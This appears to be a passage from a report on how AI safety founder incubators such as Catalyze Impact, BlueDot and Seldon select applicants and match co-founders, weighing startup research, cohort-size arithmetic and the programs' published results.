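Candidates can complete a ten-hour application over a weekend, but few employers will give them a month off for a four-week trial, so many would have to resign before knowing whether they had a place. People with children, mortgages or visas tied to their employer are the least able to take that risk. Students and people with savings can take it more easily, so a program may unintentionally end up with a young, well-off group.

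Paying candidates helps only if the pay covers their costs. Catalyze Impact budgeted $149,000 to house its 20 pilot participants in London for two months, or about $3,700 per person per month. It considered asking them to arrange and pay for their own housing if it couldn't raise enough money, but its $2,400 monthly stipend would not have covered rent at that price.

Someone with two children might sensibly refuse to leave a job for a trial that most candidates will fail, but happily leave it for a funded organization. A trial that excludes people who can't get away may therefore lose willing founders. Founding an organization also demands flexibility, though, so some of the people excluded may not have been able to do it anyway. *How I got accepted into AIM's Charity Entrepreneurship* describes a friend who won a place but turned it down because he wasn't flexible enough at the time.

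A program can avoid some of this by making the trial part-time, so people can do it in the evenings, and by paying them a professional rate. Paying 20 candidates $8,000 each for a full-time month would cost $160,000, less than the largest single award from BlueDot's Incubator Week. A program can also give people time to leave their jobs. For its 2026 round, Charity Entrepreneurship scheduled seven weeks between offers in mid-December and the start of the program on February 1.

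### A task that would test founding

A research test might ask candidates to reproduce a published experiment in 20 hours, and Ana would easily beat Ben at that. A test of founding ability should involve working with other people, a limited budget and a plan that goes wrong.

For example, a program could pay each finalist for 20 hours of work over two weeks and give them $2,000 to find out whether anyone needs a service that tests AI agents before companies use them. Each finalist would interview five possible users, hire a freelancer to build a rough demonstration, and write a one-page plan. After the first week, staff would announce that a large AI company had released a free tool that did most of what the proposed service would do. Finalists would then decide whether to continue, change the plan or stop.

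Finally, each finalist would defend that decision to a specialist who raised one strong objection and one weak one, without saying which was which. A good founder should change the plan in response to the strong objection and hold firm on the weak one, so this would help to tell determined people from closed-minded ones. Two assessors would score the work separately, using the plan, a recording of the discussion and the freelancer's account of what the finalist was like to work for. A finalist who decided to stop the project could earn full marks if the reasons were good.

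Ana might write the best analysis of the free tool, while Ben would probably learn more from the users and get better work from the freelancer. If finalists' scores closely matched their publication records, the task would be just another research test, and the program should redesign it.

The program would also have to check that the two assessors usually agreed, and that people got similar scores on a second version of the task. It could then validate the task in the same way as an AI model's ratings, by hiding the scores from the staff who choose founders and comparing those scores with specialists' judgments a few years later. The task would be worth keeping if its scores predicted those judgments better than the interview alone did.

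Hiding the scores would prevent most of the range restriction, because the program would admit founders with high and low scores. If the task's true validity were 0.3, the program would need to follow about 85 founders to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the program admitted only the top tenth by task score, it would need to follow more than 450. Catalyze's pilot produced only 11 organizations, so Catalyze would need other programs to use the same task.

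## Matching co-founders

A task like that assesses one person at a time, but many programs want founders to start in pairs. Ana, the researcher, and Ben, the manager, could both score well and still be unable to run an organization together. Management researchers have run field experiments on what makes startup teams work, but most used students and lasted a year or less, so they show more about how partnerships begin than how they end.

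### Where the 65% figure comes from

Advice on choosing a co-founder often starts with the claim that 65% of startups fail because of people problems. The number comes from *What Do Venture Capitalists Do* (Gorman and Sahlman, 1989), which reports the results of a questionnaire sent to about 100 venture capitalists in December 1984. The 49 who replied could each describe up to three companies that had fallen so far short of their goals that their independent survival was in doubt. They then ranked the causes from a printed list. They described 96 such companies and ranked "ineffective senior management" as the most important cause for 62 of them (65%).

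The list had no entry for conflict between founders. An ineffective senior manager could be a founder who fought with a partner, a solo founder who couldn't sell, or an executive the investors had brought in. Investors blamed senior management alone in only seven of the 96 cases, and said that late or unsuccessful product development had contributed in about half.

Gorman and Sahlman were wary of the result. Investors deal mostly with a company's senior managers, so they may see any failure of the company as a failure of those managers. When a company is in trouble, the founder wants to keep it going while the investor wants to save money and time, and each may start to see the other as the problem.

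The claim changed as people repeated it. *Introduction*, the first chapter of the 2012 book *The Founder's Dilemmas* by Noam Wasserman, a business professor who studied thousands of founders, accurately presents the figure as investors' opinion about problems within management teams, although it calls the troubled companies failures. But in a recorded talk, *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman described the finding as being about "interpersonal tensions within the founding team" and between founders and the people they hired. Zhang wrote in Harvard's student newspaper (*HBS Prof. Publishes Book on Start-Ups*) that startups were most likely to fail because of personal disagreements. Navarro (2015), a chief executive, wrote that 65% of startups fail because of problems within management teams, without mentioning that this was 49 investors' opinion of companies they had picked out.

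Wasserman's book also cites a figure of 61%, from a study that asked investors which problems they thought might occur in their companies. In a newer and much larger survey, *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions*, 885 venture capitalists again attributed success and failure more to the team than to the business. Experienced investors' opinions are useful evidence, but a program can't learn from them how often co-founders fall out or how many organizations close because of it.

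### Whether a founder needs a partner

Many investors are reluctant to back solo founders, and some matching services assume that a partner you have just met is better than none. Greenberg and Mollick (2020) noted in *Sole Survivors* that hardly anyone had tested this. They surveyed the founders of 3,526 ventures that had raised money on Kickstarter. Of these ventures, 28% had one founder, 31% had two, and 41% had three or more.

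After adjusting for funding, industry, experience and other differences, Greenberg and Mollick estimated that the odds of running an ongoing for-profit business were 2.6 times as high for solo founders as for teams of three or more. If a larger team had a 50% chance, a comparable solo founder would have about a 72% chance. Solo founders were also less likely than pairs or larger teams to have shut down. They earned more revenue than pairs and about as much as larger teams.

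The study doesn't show whether nonprofits with one founder are less likely to last. Solo founders had 42% lower odds of running an ongoing nonprofit or artistic venture, but the researchers sorted every venture into one of three groups: ongoing businesses, ongoing nonprofit or artistic ventures, and ventures that had stopped. Each solo founder who chose to start a business therefore lowered the nonprofit figure, even if no nonprofit had closed.

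Greenberg and Mollick call their research descriptive, because people choose whether to found alone and those who do may be unusually capable. A solo venture may also survive because one person can keep it going in the evenings, while three founders need three incomes. In data from Y Combinator and from Crunchbase, a database of startups, however, solo founders were at a disadvantage, though a smaller one if they had broad or deep experience.

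On this evidence, a program shouldn't reject people for applying alone, and certainly shouldn't push them into a partnership they have doubts about. Cara, the hypothetical all-rounder, might do well alone, while Ana probably needs a co-founder.

### Choosing the team, the idea or both

Founders usually choose both their partners and their idea. In *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, Boss, Dahlander and colleagues (2023) tested these two choices separately in a compulsory business course at a German university. They randomly divided 939 students into four groups, who could choose their teammates, their idea, both, or neither. Students who could choose teammates had about 30 minutes in a hallway to form teams of three, with a bell every two minutes to make them move on to someone new. Teams that couldn't choose an idea received one of 15 that the researchers had prepared.

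After 11 weeks, each of the 310 teams submitted a pitch of up to ten slides. Forty entrepreneurs and investors judged the pitches without knowing who had written them. Three judges scored each one on qualities such as novelty, feasibility and market potential, and divided an imaginary $1 million among the pitches they had read.

The table compares the other three groups with the teams that chose neither. Overall scores are in standard deviations, and estimated chances of success are in percentage points.

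| What the team chose | Overall score, adjusted | Overall score, unadjusted | Judges' estimate of success | Team's own estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | +0.20 | +0.05 | +4 | −7 |
| Idea only | +0.40 | +0.27 | +9 | −1 |
| Both | +0.10 | +0.10 | +2 | +14 |

Teams that chose both their members and their idea scored only 0.10 above teams that chose neither, a difference that could easily be chance. If the benefits of the two choices had added up, the difference would have been about 0.60. Among teams that chose their own idea, those with randomly assigned members did better than those whose members had picked each other.

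The comparison between choosing only members and choosing both members and idea is less reliable. Teams that chose both did slightly better in the unadjusted averages, and did worse than teams that chose only their members only after Boss and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges, mentors and semesters. Teams that chose only their idea did best with or without the adjustment.

Students who chose their idea got one that suited their interests and skills better, which explained about 13% of the benefit of choosing an idea. Better ideas don't seem to explain the benefit, because a separate group of raters saw no clear difference in quality between a sample of the students' ideas and the prepared ones. Students who chose their teammates were more likely to end up with people they had already wanted to work with, which explained about 18% of the benefit of choosing teammates.

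Boss and colleagues investigated why letting teams choose both their teammates and their idea did so little. Self-chosen teams were more alike in gender and field of study, but this didn't explain the result. Their best guess is overconfidence. Teams that had chosen both rated their chance of success 14 points higher than teams that had chosen neither, while the judges saw little difference. The confident teams may have stopped looking for flaws too early. Boss and colleagues present this as initial evidence and didn't test it, for example by giving some of these teams a harsh critic.

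The experiment measured pitches, which are only an early step in building an organization. Choosing both also made members about nine percentage points less likely to leave their team. Founders who will work together for years might sensibly accept a slightly worse first plan to get a partner who is more likely to stay. The experiment also used random teams as its comparison, so it can't show how well program staff would do by matching people carefully.

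A program could still borrow from the design that did best. It could assign partners at random for the first few projects and let each pair choose its own problem. Participants would choose a co-founder only after working with several people, and specialists would look for flaws in the new pair's plan before anyone funded it.

### Who else is in the room

Friendships can also affect what a team learns from the rest of its cohort. Hasan and Koning (2019), in *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance*, ran an experiment at a startup bootcamp. If a team's members knew few other participants when they arrived, their prototype was about two-thirds of a standard deviation better when the teams working nearby performed one standard deviation better. Teams with many existing contacts talked to their neighbors less, and their neighbors' performance did not affect their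 own.

The friendships in this study were with other people at the bootcamp, so it isn't evidence about whether co-founders should know each other. It is still relevant to AI safety programs, whose participants may have met in earlier fellowships. An incubator could seat newcomers next to its strongest teams, because newcomers have the most to gain and people who already know many of the participants would probably lose little by sitting elsewhere.

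Hoogendoorn, Parker and van Praag (2014), in *Ability Dispersion and Team Performance*, studied how much teammates should differ in reasoning ability. They gave 573 students in Amsterdam a 36-puzzle test and used the scores to form 49 teams of about 12. Some teams combined the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of a class, and others had members with similar scores. Each team then ran a real company for a year, making sales and paying taxes.

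Sales and profits were highest in teams whose members differed moderately in ability, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the team's average score, or between four and five puzzles for a typical team. According to the abstract of the published version, *Smart or diverse start-up teams?*, a team's average ability was unrelated to its performance.

Hoogendoorn and colleagues suggest that people of similar ability form small groups within a team, each working on a different task, so that some variety in ability spreads effort across more tasks but too much leaves too many people on the less productive ones. A team of two can't split into groups this way. The study also measured general reasoning, which is different from having one partner who knows research and another who can manage. It therefore gives a program little reason to pair a high scorer with a low scorer.

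### Three ways to make a match

Catalyze Impact planned to match people within its cohort by having them work together, first online and then in London. The early assignments would also help develop plans for real organizations. Catalyze wanted at least three in five participants to find a co-founder and still be working with them four months after the program ended.

Participants in this design can compare several partners on similar work before choosing one, but they also feel pressure to choose someone. A participant who has moved to London for two months and sees everyone else paired up may settle for a partner they would have turned down at home.

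BlueDot's Incubator Week starts with people who already know each other. Its staff point out that inviting a friend to try founding for five days is a much smaller request than asking them to co-found an organization. During the week, each pair talks to experts about what they want to build. People admitted alone work only on the problem and the pitch, so the week doesn't test a partnership for them.

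People in these pairs choose both their partner and their project, the combination that produced overconfident teams in Germany. The calls with experts therefore matter, especially since BlueDot may fund a confident pair soon afterward. Almost anyone can stay polite for five days, so the week can't fully test how a pair gets along. BlueDot relies on their earlier history for that.

In a third design, an organization hires one founder and then looks for another. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did this when it turned its support for AI safety groups, most of them at universities, into a separate project. It hired Agustín Covarrubias to plan the spin-off, then advertised for a co-founder whose skills would complement his. Candidates could test the partnership through paid contracts, for example by running a pilot program. CEA expected to pay $50 to $80 an hour for work in the US before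 the spin-off. It asked for a commitment of at least six months, but only if the project got funding.

This makes it easy to search for a missing skill, because the first founder's strengths are already known. It also lets the second person try the job without committing their career to it. But the partners don't start as equals. Covarrubias had been working on the plan for a couple of months. CEA promised that the new co-founder would help shape it, but someone who joins later may find that the most important decisions have already been made.

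### How pool size changes the odds

Catalyze's staff expected a smaller cohort to produce proportionally fewer partnerships, because each person would have less choice. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If each possible partner suits Ana with probability p, and there are n of them, then:

chance of at least one suitable partner = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each possible partner has a 10% chance of suiting Ana, independently of the others. In a cohort of eight, she has seven possible partners and a 52% chance that at least one suits her. In a cohort of 20, she has 19 possible partners and an 86% chance.

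But Ana does research, and she may need a generalist. If half of the 20 are generalists, she has only ten possible partners, and her chance falls to 65%. The partner must also want to work with her. If only half of the people who suit Ana would choose her, p falls to 0.05 and her chance to 40%.

| People in the cohort | Anyone could be a partner | Only the other role | Other role, and the choice is mutual |
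|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52% | 34% | 19% |
| 20 | 86% | 65% | 40% |
| 50 | 99% | 93% | 72% |

Even these figures are too high, because two researchers may both want the same generalist. With 20 people and the strictest conditions, at most four pairs could form on average, leaving at least 12 people without a partner. To reach its target of three in five, Catalyze would need a given researcher and generalist to have about a 9% chance of suiting each other, even if no two people competed for the same partner and every pair stayed together.

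The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally easy to match. If half of the participants suited nobody, and the other half found each person suitable with probability 0.2, the average would still be 0.1. But in a cohort of 20, only 49% of people would find someone suitable, compared with 86% before, and doubling the cohort would hardly help. A program with many unmatched participants should therefore check whether the same people keep failing to find partners before it pays for more places.

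Time also limits the search. If a useful joint assignment takes a week, Ana can try only four partners in a month. If she picked those four at random from the ten generalists, her chance of finding a good match would be no better than if the pool had only four people. A larger pool helps only if she can guess from a conversation or a profile whom to try first.

Matching events and databases are an easy way to start those first conversations. AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting organizations in the field, keeps a database of vetted founders. It also held an event in San Francisco that drew 50 people, and grouped them by the problem they worked on. Grouping people this way gives them something to talk about, but it may also put researchers together when they need a manager. An incubator could use such an event to widen the pool before its program begins, and save the joint assignments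 for people who already have a possible co-founder in mind.

### What to settle before committing

A joint project shows whether two people can produce something together, but it may never raise the questions that could split them up a year later, such as what they would refuse to do for money. Although the experiments don't show which of these questions matter most, potential co-founders can discuss them in a single afternoon.

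Ana and Ben both want to reduce the risk from AI, but they might disagree about what that rules out. Suppose an AI company offered to fund their whole team in exchange for using their tests to make its models more capable. Each should write down separately whether they would accept, and what evidence would convince them to close the organization. If they talked first, the less confident partner might defer to the other.

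Co-founders also have to decide who has the final say. Equal partners can share most decisions, but somebody has to decide if Ana wants to spend the last $50,000 on computing power and Ben wants to spend it on hiring. In a company, the founder with more voting shares can outvote the other. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so control depends on job titles and on who sits on the board. Ana could have the final say on research and Ben on money and staff, although a research plan that costs too much would fall under both.

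Equally committed co-founders may be able to take very different risks. If Ana can live on savings for a year and Ben has a mortgage, she may want to try for a large, uncertain grant while he looks for a small, certain one. Co-founders should tell each other how long they could go without pay and how much funding they would need before quitting their jobs. CEA reduced this problem by not asking its second founder to commit until the funding was available.

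Asking potential co-founders how they handle conflict is unreliable, because nearly everyone claims to welcome honest feedback. A founder who secretly rewrote her assistant's code might do the same to her co-founder's budget. A trial needs to include a real disagreement, such as a deadline that forces the pair to drop one partner's favorite idea. Afterward, staff could privately ask each partner to describe their worst argument. If one describes a serious argument and the other can't think of any, one of them has been hiding something or hasn't been listening.

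Finally, co-founders should agree on what happens if one of them leaves. Losing a founder tends to leave a startup smaller and more likely to close. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* found that losing another early member shrinks a firm about as much, for at least ten years, while losing someone who joined later does only slight and temporary damage. An agreement can prevent a dispute over the departure, though not the departure itself. Co-founders should decide how much notice each must give, who would continue to run the organization, and what happens to unfinished research while neither of them wants to leave, because agreeing is easier then.

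### Complementary skills or shared history

People tend to choose partners they already trust, even if someone else would bring more useful skills. Boss and colleagues note that the sociologist Martin Ruef and his co-authors called this a "competency discount." In the German experiment, students who chose only their teammates ended up with people whose task preferences were more similar to their own. If Ana chose a friend from her research fellowship, they would understand each other well, but both might avoid managing people.

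Whether co-founders know each other as friends or from work seems to affect how stable their team is. According to SmartCompany, Wasserman's analysis found that teams of friends and relatives were the most common startup teams and the least stable. Martin Gonzalez, who created a research program on founders at Google, told Mirasol (*Founder strife blamed for startup failures*) that partnerships between former co-workers or acquaintances were more stable. One likely reason is that colleagues have seen each other miss deadlines and take criticism, while friends may avoid arguments to protect the friendship.

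Research on early employees has similar findings. Strategic Management Society's *When and When Not to Hire Personal Connections for Your Startup* describes a study in which young firms did better when they hired people from the founders' previous jobs in the first three years. Firms that hired the founders' elementary school classmates did worse than firms that hired none. But university ties were associated with better performance, and hiring an employee is easier to reverse than choosing a co-founder.

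The ideal partner would have a shared history with the founder and different skills. The investor TinySeed's *Founding Team Vs. Solo Founder, Which Is Better?* says teams formed for both reasons do best, but only about 10% of startups have one. Such partners may be even rarer in AI safety, where many people have worked only with other researchers. Ana should start with people who did a different job from hers in the same place, such as the person who ran her fellowship.

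If Ana can't find a manager she already trusts, her choice depends on which gap would be easier to fill. Two researchers who trust each other would still need a manager, and good managers are scarce in the field. A researcher and a manager who have just met need time working together, which a program can provide. Four weeks of full-time joint work would give Ana and Ben about 160 hours together, more than many old friends have spent working with each other.

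## What the AI safety founder programs have reported so far

A few AI safety programs have brought founders together and published the results. Their reports are more relevant evidence than experiments on students, but staff wrote most of them to attract applicants and donors. Catalyze Impact's pilot is the most useful case because Catalyze set its targets before selecting participants.

### Catalyze's targets and its eleven organizations

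In its proposal, Catalyze Impact aimed for at least 30% of its organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Its other main target was for 60% of participants to still have a co-founder four months after the program. Catalyze also hoped for good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine-learning conferences.

Catalyze Impact had budgeted $635,000 for its program and said a reduced version would need at least $260,000. By early summer 2024 it had raised about $130,000 but decided to run an adjusted program anyway. The pilot took place between November 2024 and February 2025, most of a year later than planned. Catalyze then introduced the eleven organizations that had taken part.

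| Organization | Planned work | Founders listed | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Threat models and tests of safeguards for AI agents | 2 | $400,000 |
| A company in stealth | Tools for automating safety research | 1 | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | Tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware | 1 | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Brain recordings in mice, as a step toward emulating whole brains | 3 | Not stated |
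| More Light | Protection for insiders who speak up about AI companies | 1 | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | AI agents that do safety research | 1 | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Software for using AI models safely even if they misbehave | 1 | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | Research methods that adapt to context | 1 | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | $50,000 to $200,000 |
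| Aintelope | Simulated agents with brain-like safety mechanisms | 2 | $475,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for employees of AI companies | 2 | $264,000 to $532,000 |

To reach 30%, four of the eleven would have had to raise more than $1 million. Only TamperSec asked for that much, and Netholabs didn't name a figure. The other nine would have missed the target even if donors had met their requests in full. Perhaps these founders were planning smaller organizations than Catalyze had imagined, or asked for what they thought they could get.

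Catalyze's final report, written a few months after the program, highlighted three organizations. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000, Wiser Human had raised $15,000, and Coordinal Research, formed by merging Lyra with the company in stealth, had raised $110,000. Together they had raised nearly $315,000, less than a third of what the target required from a single organization. The year wasn't over, so these figures don't settle whether Catalyze met its target.

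The money also came through Catalyze Impact's donor network. In each round, Catalyze shows the network three to six proposals, mainly from its own incubator. Donors who join already like what Catalyze does, so their grants are a weaker endorsement than the same sum from a funder who compares these founders with founders from elsewhere.

It is unclear whether Catalyze met its co-founder target. Seven of the eleven organizations listed a single founder. Of the 16 founders named, nine (56%) had a partner, just under three in five. Including the two who merged their organizations, the total is 11 of 16 (69%). But some teams may have known each other before they applied, and the list omits any participant who left without an organization.

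At least one of the eleven, TamperSec, had also started before the program did. Its founder had worked on it full-time since September 2024, with help from two other programs and a grantmaking fund. Netholabs was probably well under way too, since it was already planning its third animal research facility. Catalyze may have helped both a great deal, but "incubated 11 organizations" includes helping existing organizations as well as starting new ones.

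### Eleven months faster, by the founders' own estimate

Catalyze's participants estimated that the program had sped up their path to founding by about 11 months on average. After the online phase, 66% rated the time as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% did after the London phase.

The estimate of 11 months relies on participants' guesses about what would have happened without the program. After four exciting months with mentors and other founders, they will probably imagine a slow and lonely alternative. They might be right, but they might also have joined another program in the spring. Catalyze could have checked this easily by asking all 200 or so applicants when they expected to launch if they were rejected, and then looking up when the rejected applicants did launch.

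It is also unclear how Catalyze Impact's 11-month average treats participants who thought they would never have founded anything without the program. In its final report, Catalyze presented 11 months as the average acceleration, but in a September 2025 job advertisement it said participants thought the program had either enabled their organization or accelerated it by 11 months on average. If the average left out those who thought the program had enabled their organization, it understates how much participants thought the program had helped. If Catalyze gave each of them a number, such as 36 months, two or three people could account for much of the average.

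The rise in ratings from 66% to 85% suggests that participants found the in-person phase more useful, unless the least satisfied had left before the second survey. The ratings don't show whether Catalyze chose the right 20 or so people, because the rejected applicants might have enjoyed the program just as much.

### What happened to Coordinal and Luthien

Ronak Mehta, who had founded Lyra, said in a testimonial for Catalyze that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the program. His account of winding Coordinal down in 2026 is much more informative.

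Mehta began working with one partner during the program, and the two split in late January 2025. He then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, the founder of the stealth company. When they sought donations, they said that their team had formed during the program. They separated in October 2025. In November Mehta started again with a third partner, whom he left in late January 2026.

Catalyze would have counted both Mehta and Thibodeau as successes if it had applied its four-month test to them in June 2025, but four months later they had split. Mehta had no complaint about his partners, but he thought he should have trusted his doubts earlier or worked alone from the start. He described the advice to find a co-founder as partly a hedge for funders. This is one founder's experience, but it is a good reason to check on partnerships again after a year or two.

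Catalyze deserves only part of the credit for Mehta's funding. It introduced both Coordinal founders to the investor who later provided their $125,000, but the investor turned them down when they pitched at Catalyze. In April 2025, someone from a coworking space reintroduced them, Mehta spent three hours on a single email, and the investor reversed the decision. The $125,000 is probably much of the funding that Catalyze reported.

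Coordinal built a system that let AI agents carry out research tasks. The system improved quickly on a standard test in early 2026, but the business did less well. When Mehta gave the app to a friend that February, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta thought he had tried to do three jobs at once and had kept building for himself when he should have been showing people results. In April, Coefficient Giving declined his request for $1 million, citing too little research experience, and he stopped.

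Luthien, founded by former Meta machine-learning engineer Jai Dhyani, raised more at first. By his count, it raised about $200,000, including a one-time grant of $150,000 from a single fund. It then changed from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, saying that grants moved too slowly and that Seldon's accelerator, which it had joined, required the change. By then Dhyani had a co-founder, Scott Wofford.

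Luthien was due to pitch at Seldon's demo day in April 2026. By that summer, Dhyani had moved on to a new nonprofit project. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* refers readers to a post-mortem of Luthien and says the new project is funded with about $30,000 left over from Luthien.

The two organizations with the most early money in Catalyze's report both closed within about a year and a half of the program. Anyone who had treated early funding as proof that Catalyze picked well would have cited these two as the best evidence. Still, most startups fail, and two closures out of eleven would be unremarkable even for a very good selector. Mehta also stopped partly because AI companies were releasing tools that did what his did, and a founder who keeps going after that is not obviously a better choice.

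A work trial might have revealed some of what went wrong. Requiring finalists to show a rough version to five users within two weeks would have revealed whether they liked sharing unfinished work. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and Mehta's technical record would have impressed most panels.

### How $10 million might be spread

BlueDot first brought seven people to its London office for five days, aiming to find at least one pair of co-founders ready to build something. By Friday, the participants had written six documents, each describing a problem and a proposed solution. The following week, BlueDot said it was still working out whether it had met its goal.

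A month after the first round, *Announcing Incubator Week v2* reported that BlueDot had backed one startup, Exona, with £50,000. Exona, which prices the risks of AI models, had since raised more money and begun hiring. One funded startup from seven people is a good result for a week's work, if its founders wouldn't have started it anyway.

BlueDot now reports 50 participants and more than $10 million in external funding. Alumni are working on subjects such as shutdown resistance in AI models and tracking undeclared computing power. BlueDot doesn't say how many organizations raised the money or how much each got.

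The total raised doesn't show how the money was distributed. If the 50 participants formed 25 pairs, $10 million could mean that each pair raised $400,000, which would be remarkable for a five-day program. It could also mean that one company raised $8 million, four others raised $500,000 each, and 20 pairs raised nothing. A single grant as large as the one Coefficient Giving made to Jacob Tsimerman's institute could account for the whole total. Readers would learn far more from the median amount per pair, which BlueDot could publish without naming anyone.

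It is even harder to know what would have happened without the week. BlueDot selects people who are already close to founding, and some would have started something within a year. It then gives grants to the pairs it likes best, and later funders may treat those grants as a recommendation. A pair's success could therefore come from BlueDot's choice of people, its five days of help, its money or its reputation.

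Seldon Labs reports an almost identical sum of more than $10 million, raised by the companies in its first batch, which include Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Companies in the batch also signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic. Contracts are better evidence than grants that somebody wants the product, but not that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

Unlike the other programs, Seldon has quantified its own contribution. Esben Kran listed what Seldon had changed, and claimed at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6% of the total. He also credited Seldon with making Workshop Labs' funding round succeed, and said the company agreed, but didn't give the size of the round. He also listed blocking an investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission two years later. Nobody can check that figure, but keeping out a bad investor could well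 be worth more than the direct investment.

Kran's figure is still a guess by someone with an interest in the answer. But Kran has been more candid than the other programs, because he separates what the companies raised from the difference Seldon thinks it made. If other programs reported both numbers, funders could better judge how much to discount the amount raised.

Seldon Lab advertised six teams for its second demo day, within its planned range of five to ten. One of them, Luthien, had ended within months.

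Halcyon Futures has the most impressive results if measured by the size of the organizations it helped launch. Two of them, Goodfire and Transluce, are large for new safety groups. But Halcyon recruits accomplished leaders, who find it easier to hire and raise money whoever backs them, so their organizations' size is poor evidence of how much Halcyon added.

### The same founders in several programs' results

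The programs' totals overlap, so anyone who adds them up will count some organizations two or three times. MATS counts alumni who co-found organizations, Catalyze counts organizations it incubated, and Seldon counts companies in its batches. Luthien could appear in all three records. Mehta, Thibodeau and Dhyani had all been through MATS before they joined Catalyze. Coordinal also went through an accelerator called 50/50, and TamperSec went through one run by the investor Entrepreneur First.

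The overlap also makes each program look better at choosing people. By the time Dhyani applied to Seldon, MATS and Catalyze had both selected him and a fund had given him $150,000. A program could assemble an excellent cohort just by admitting people others had already picked. That is sensible and cheaper than running a work trial, but it doesn't identify any new founders. When Ryan Kidd made a small early grant to Catalyze, he acknowledged that funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieved in programs like Catalyze.

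Kidd also advised Catalyze to run a small version first and to judge the founders partly by whether funders and investors were interested. That is a reasonable quick check, but using funding to decide whom a program should have chosen is a problem, because funders have their own preferences. Mehta argues that nonprofit funders favor research credentials and ideas that people already agree on, while investors favor ordinary security products. If he is right, a program that learns from fundraising results will gradually admit more people like Ana, because Coefficient Giving is more likely to fund them, whether or not they run better organizations than people like Ben.

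Mehta has an obvious motive to criticize the funders who turned him down, and their judgment that he had "too little research experience" may have been fair, since he wanted to automate research. His point about small grants is stronger. More than half of Coordinal's $125,000 went to computing power and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Programs count such a grant as a success in their reports, but Mehta thinks a grant too small to do the job may be worse than none, because it keeps the founder trying.

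### Programs that are still too new

AI Safety Founders' two-week sprint in San Francisco has produced a result about recruitment but none yet about founding. The organizers got their funding in late November 2026 and decided to start a week later, before they had designed the program. They told everyone they knew and posted the announcement wherever they could. keesbrinkmans reports that they received five sign-ups in the first two days, three of which were spam.

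The organizers then emailed people they thought would be suitable. By December 2 they had 30 participants and were turning others away. keesbrinkmans said the emails had also brought in the most capable people, because emailing was more selective than posting on social media.

The emails clearly helped to fill the places. It is less certain whether they brought in better founders, because the organizers emailed people they already thought highly of and then judged those same people to be capable. Two days is also too short to rule out open advertising, since people deciding whether to leave a job may take longer to reply. If the organizers recorded how each participant heard about the sprint, they could compare those who were emailed with those who saw the advertising in a year.

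MATS first offered a track for founding and field-building in its 10-week autumn fellowship, which was due to end on December 4, 2026. It offered fellows $5,000 a month, housing and a compute budget. Catalyze planned to run several programs a year from 2026. If all of these programs kept similar records, together they would have enough founders within two or three years to learn something about selection.

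### A test the programs could run

The published results can't show whether staff are good at choosing founders, because the programs report only on the people they admitted. A better test would also include rejected applicants, and one program with 200 applicants and 20 places could start one with its next cohort.

Staff would first score every applicant and lock the scores so that they couldn't edit them later. They would admit the 12 highest scorers as usual and fill the remaining eight places by lottery from the next 16 applicants, having told everyone about the lottery in advance. One year and two years later, someone outside the program would find out what had become of the admitted founders, the eight who lost the lottery and as many of the other rejected applicants as possible.

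The draw measures how much the program helps, because the 16 people in it have similar scores and only luck decides which eight get in. If six of the eight winners are running an organization two years later, compared with three of the eight losers, the program may have made the difference, but with so few people it could also be chance. If 30% of people like these would found an organization without the program and 60% with it, programs would need to pool five or six cohorts, or about 42 winners and 42 losers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the program raised the share only from 30% to 45%, they would need about 20 cohorts.

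A program can test how well its staff choose by following the applicants it rejected. Like the Nigerian applicants without grants, they got no help, so a link between their scores and their later results would be evidence of good judgment. The sample sizes are more encouraging here because a program rejects so many people. If specialists graded what each person had achieved, and the scores had a true validity of 0.3, following about 120 of the 180 rejected applicants would give an 80% chance of detecting the link. At half an hour each, the calls would take 60 hours. If the program recorded only whether each person had succeeded, it would need to follow roughly twice as many people as it rejects for one cohort.

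A lottery would lose very few successful founders, though program staff may object that it wastes places on weaker ones. If the selection process has a validity of 0.3 and the base rate of success is 10%, applicants ranked 13th to 20th have about an 18% chance of success, and those ranked 21st to 28th about 16%. Drawing lots between the two groups, rather than taking the higher-ranked one, would lose the program about one successful founder every 14 cohorts.

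A more serious problem is that people who lose the draw may join another program. Given how many programs Luthien and Coordinal passed through, some certainly would. The comparison would then measure what this program adds to the alternatives, which is what its funders need to know. If the two groups did equally well, that would not show that incubators in general are useless.

The follow-up should record whether each organization still exists, whether the founders are still together, who uses their work and how much money they have raised from outside the program's network. If an organization has closed, the follow-up should record why. Specialists who don't know the scores or who won the draw could then judge the results.

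Small programs have little reason to make follow-up calls on their own, since each would have to pay for them and would learn almost nothing from eight accepted and eight rejected applicants. A funder that supports several programs could pay for the calls and require its grantees to ask the same questions. Rejected applicants might also be franker with a neutral researcher than with the staff who turned them down.
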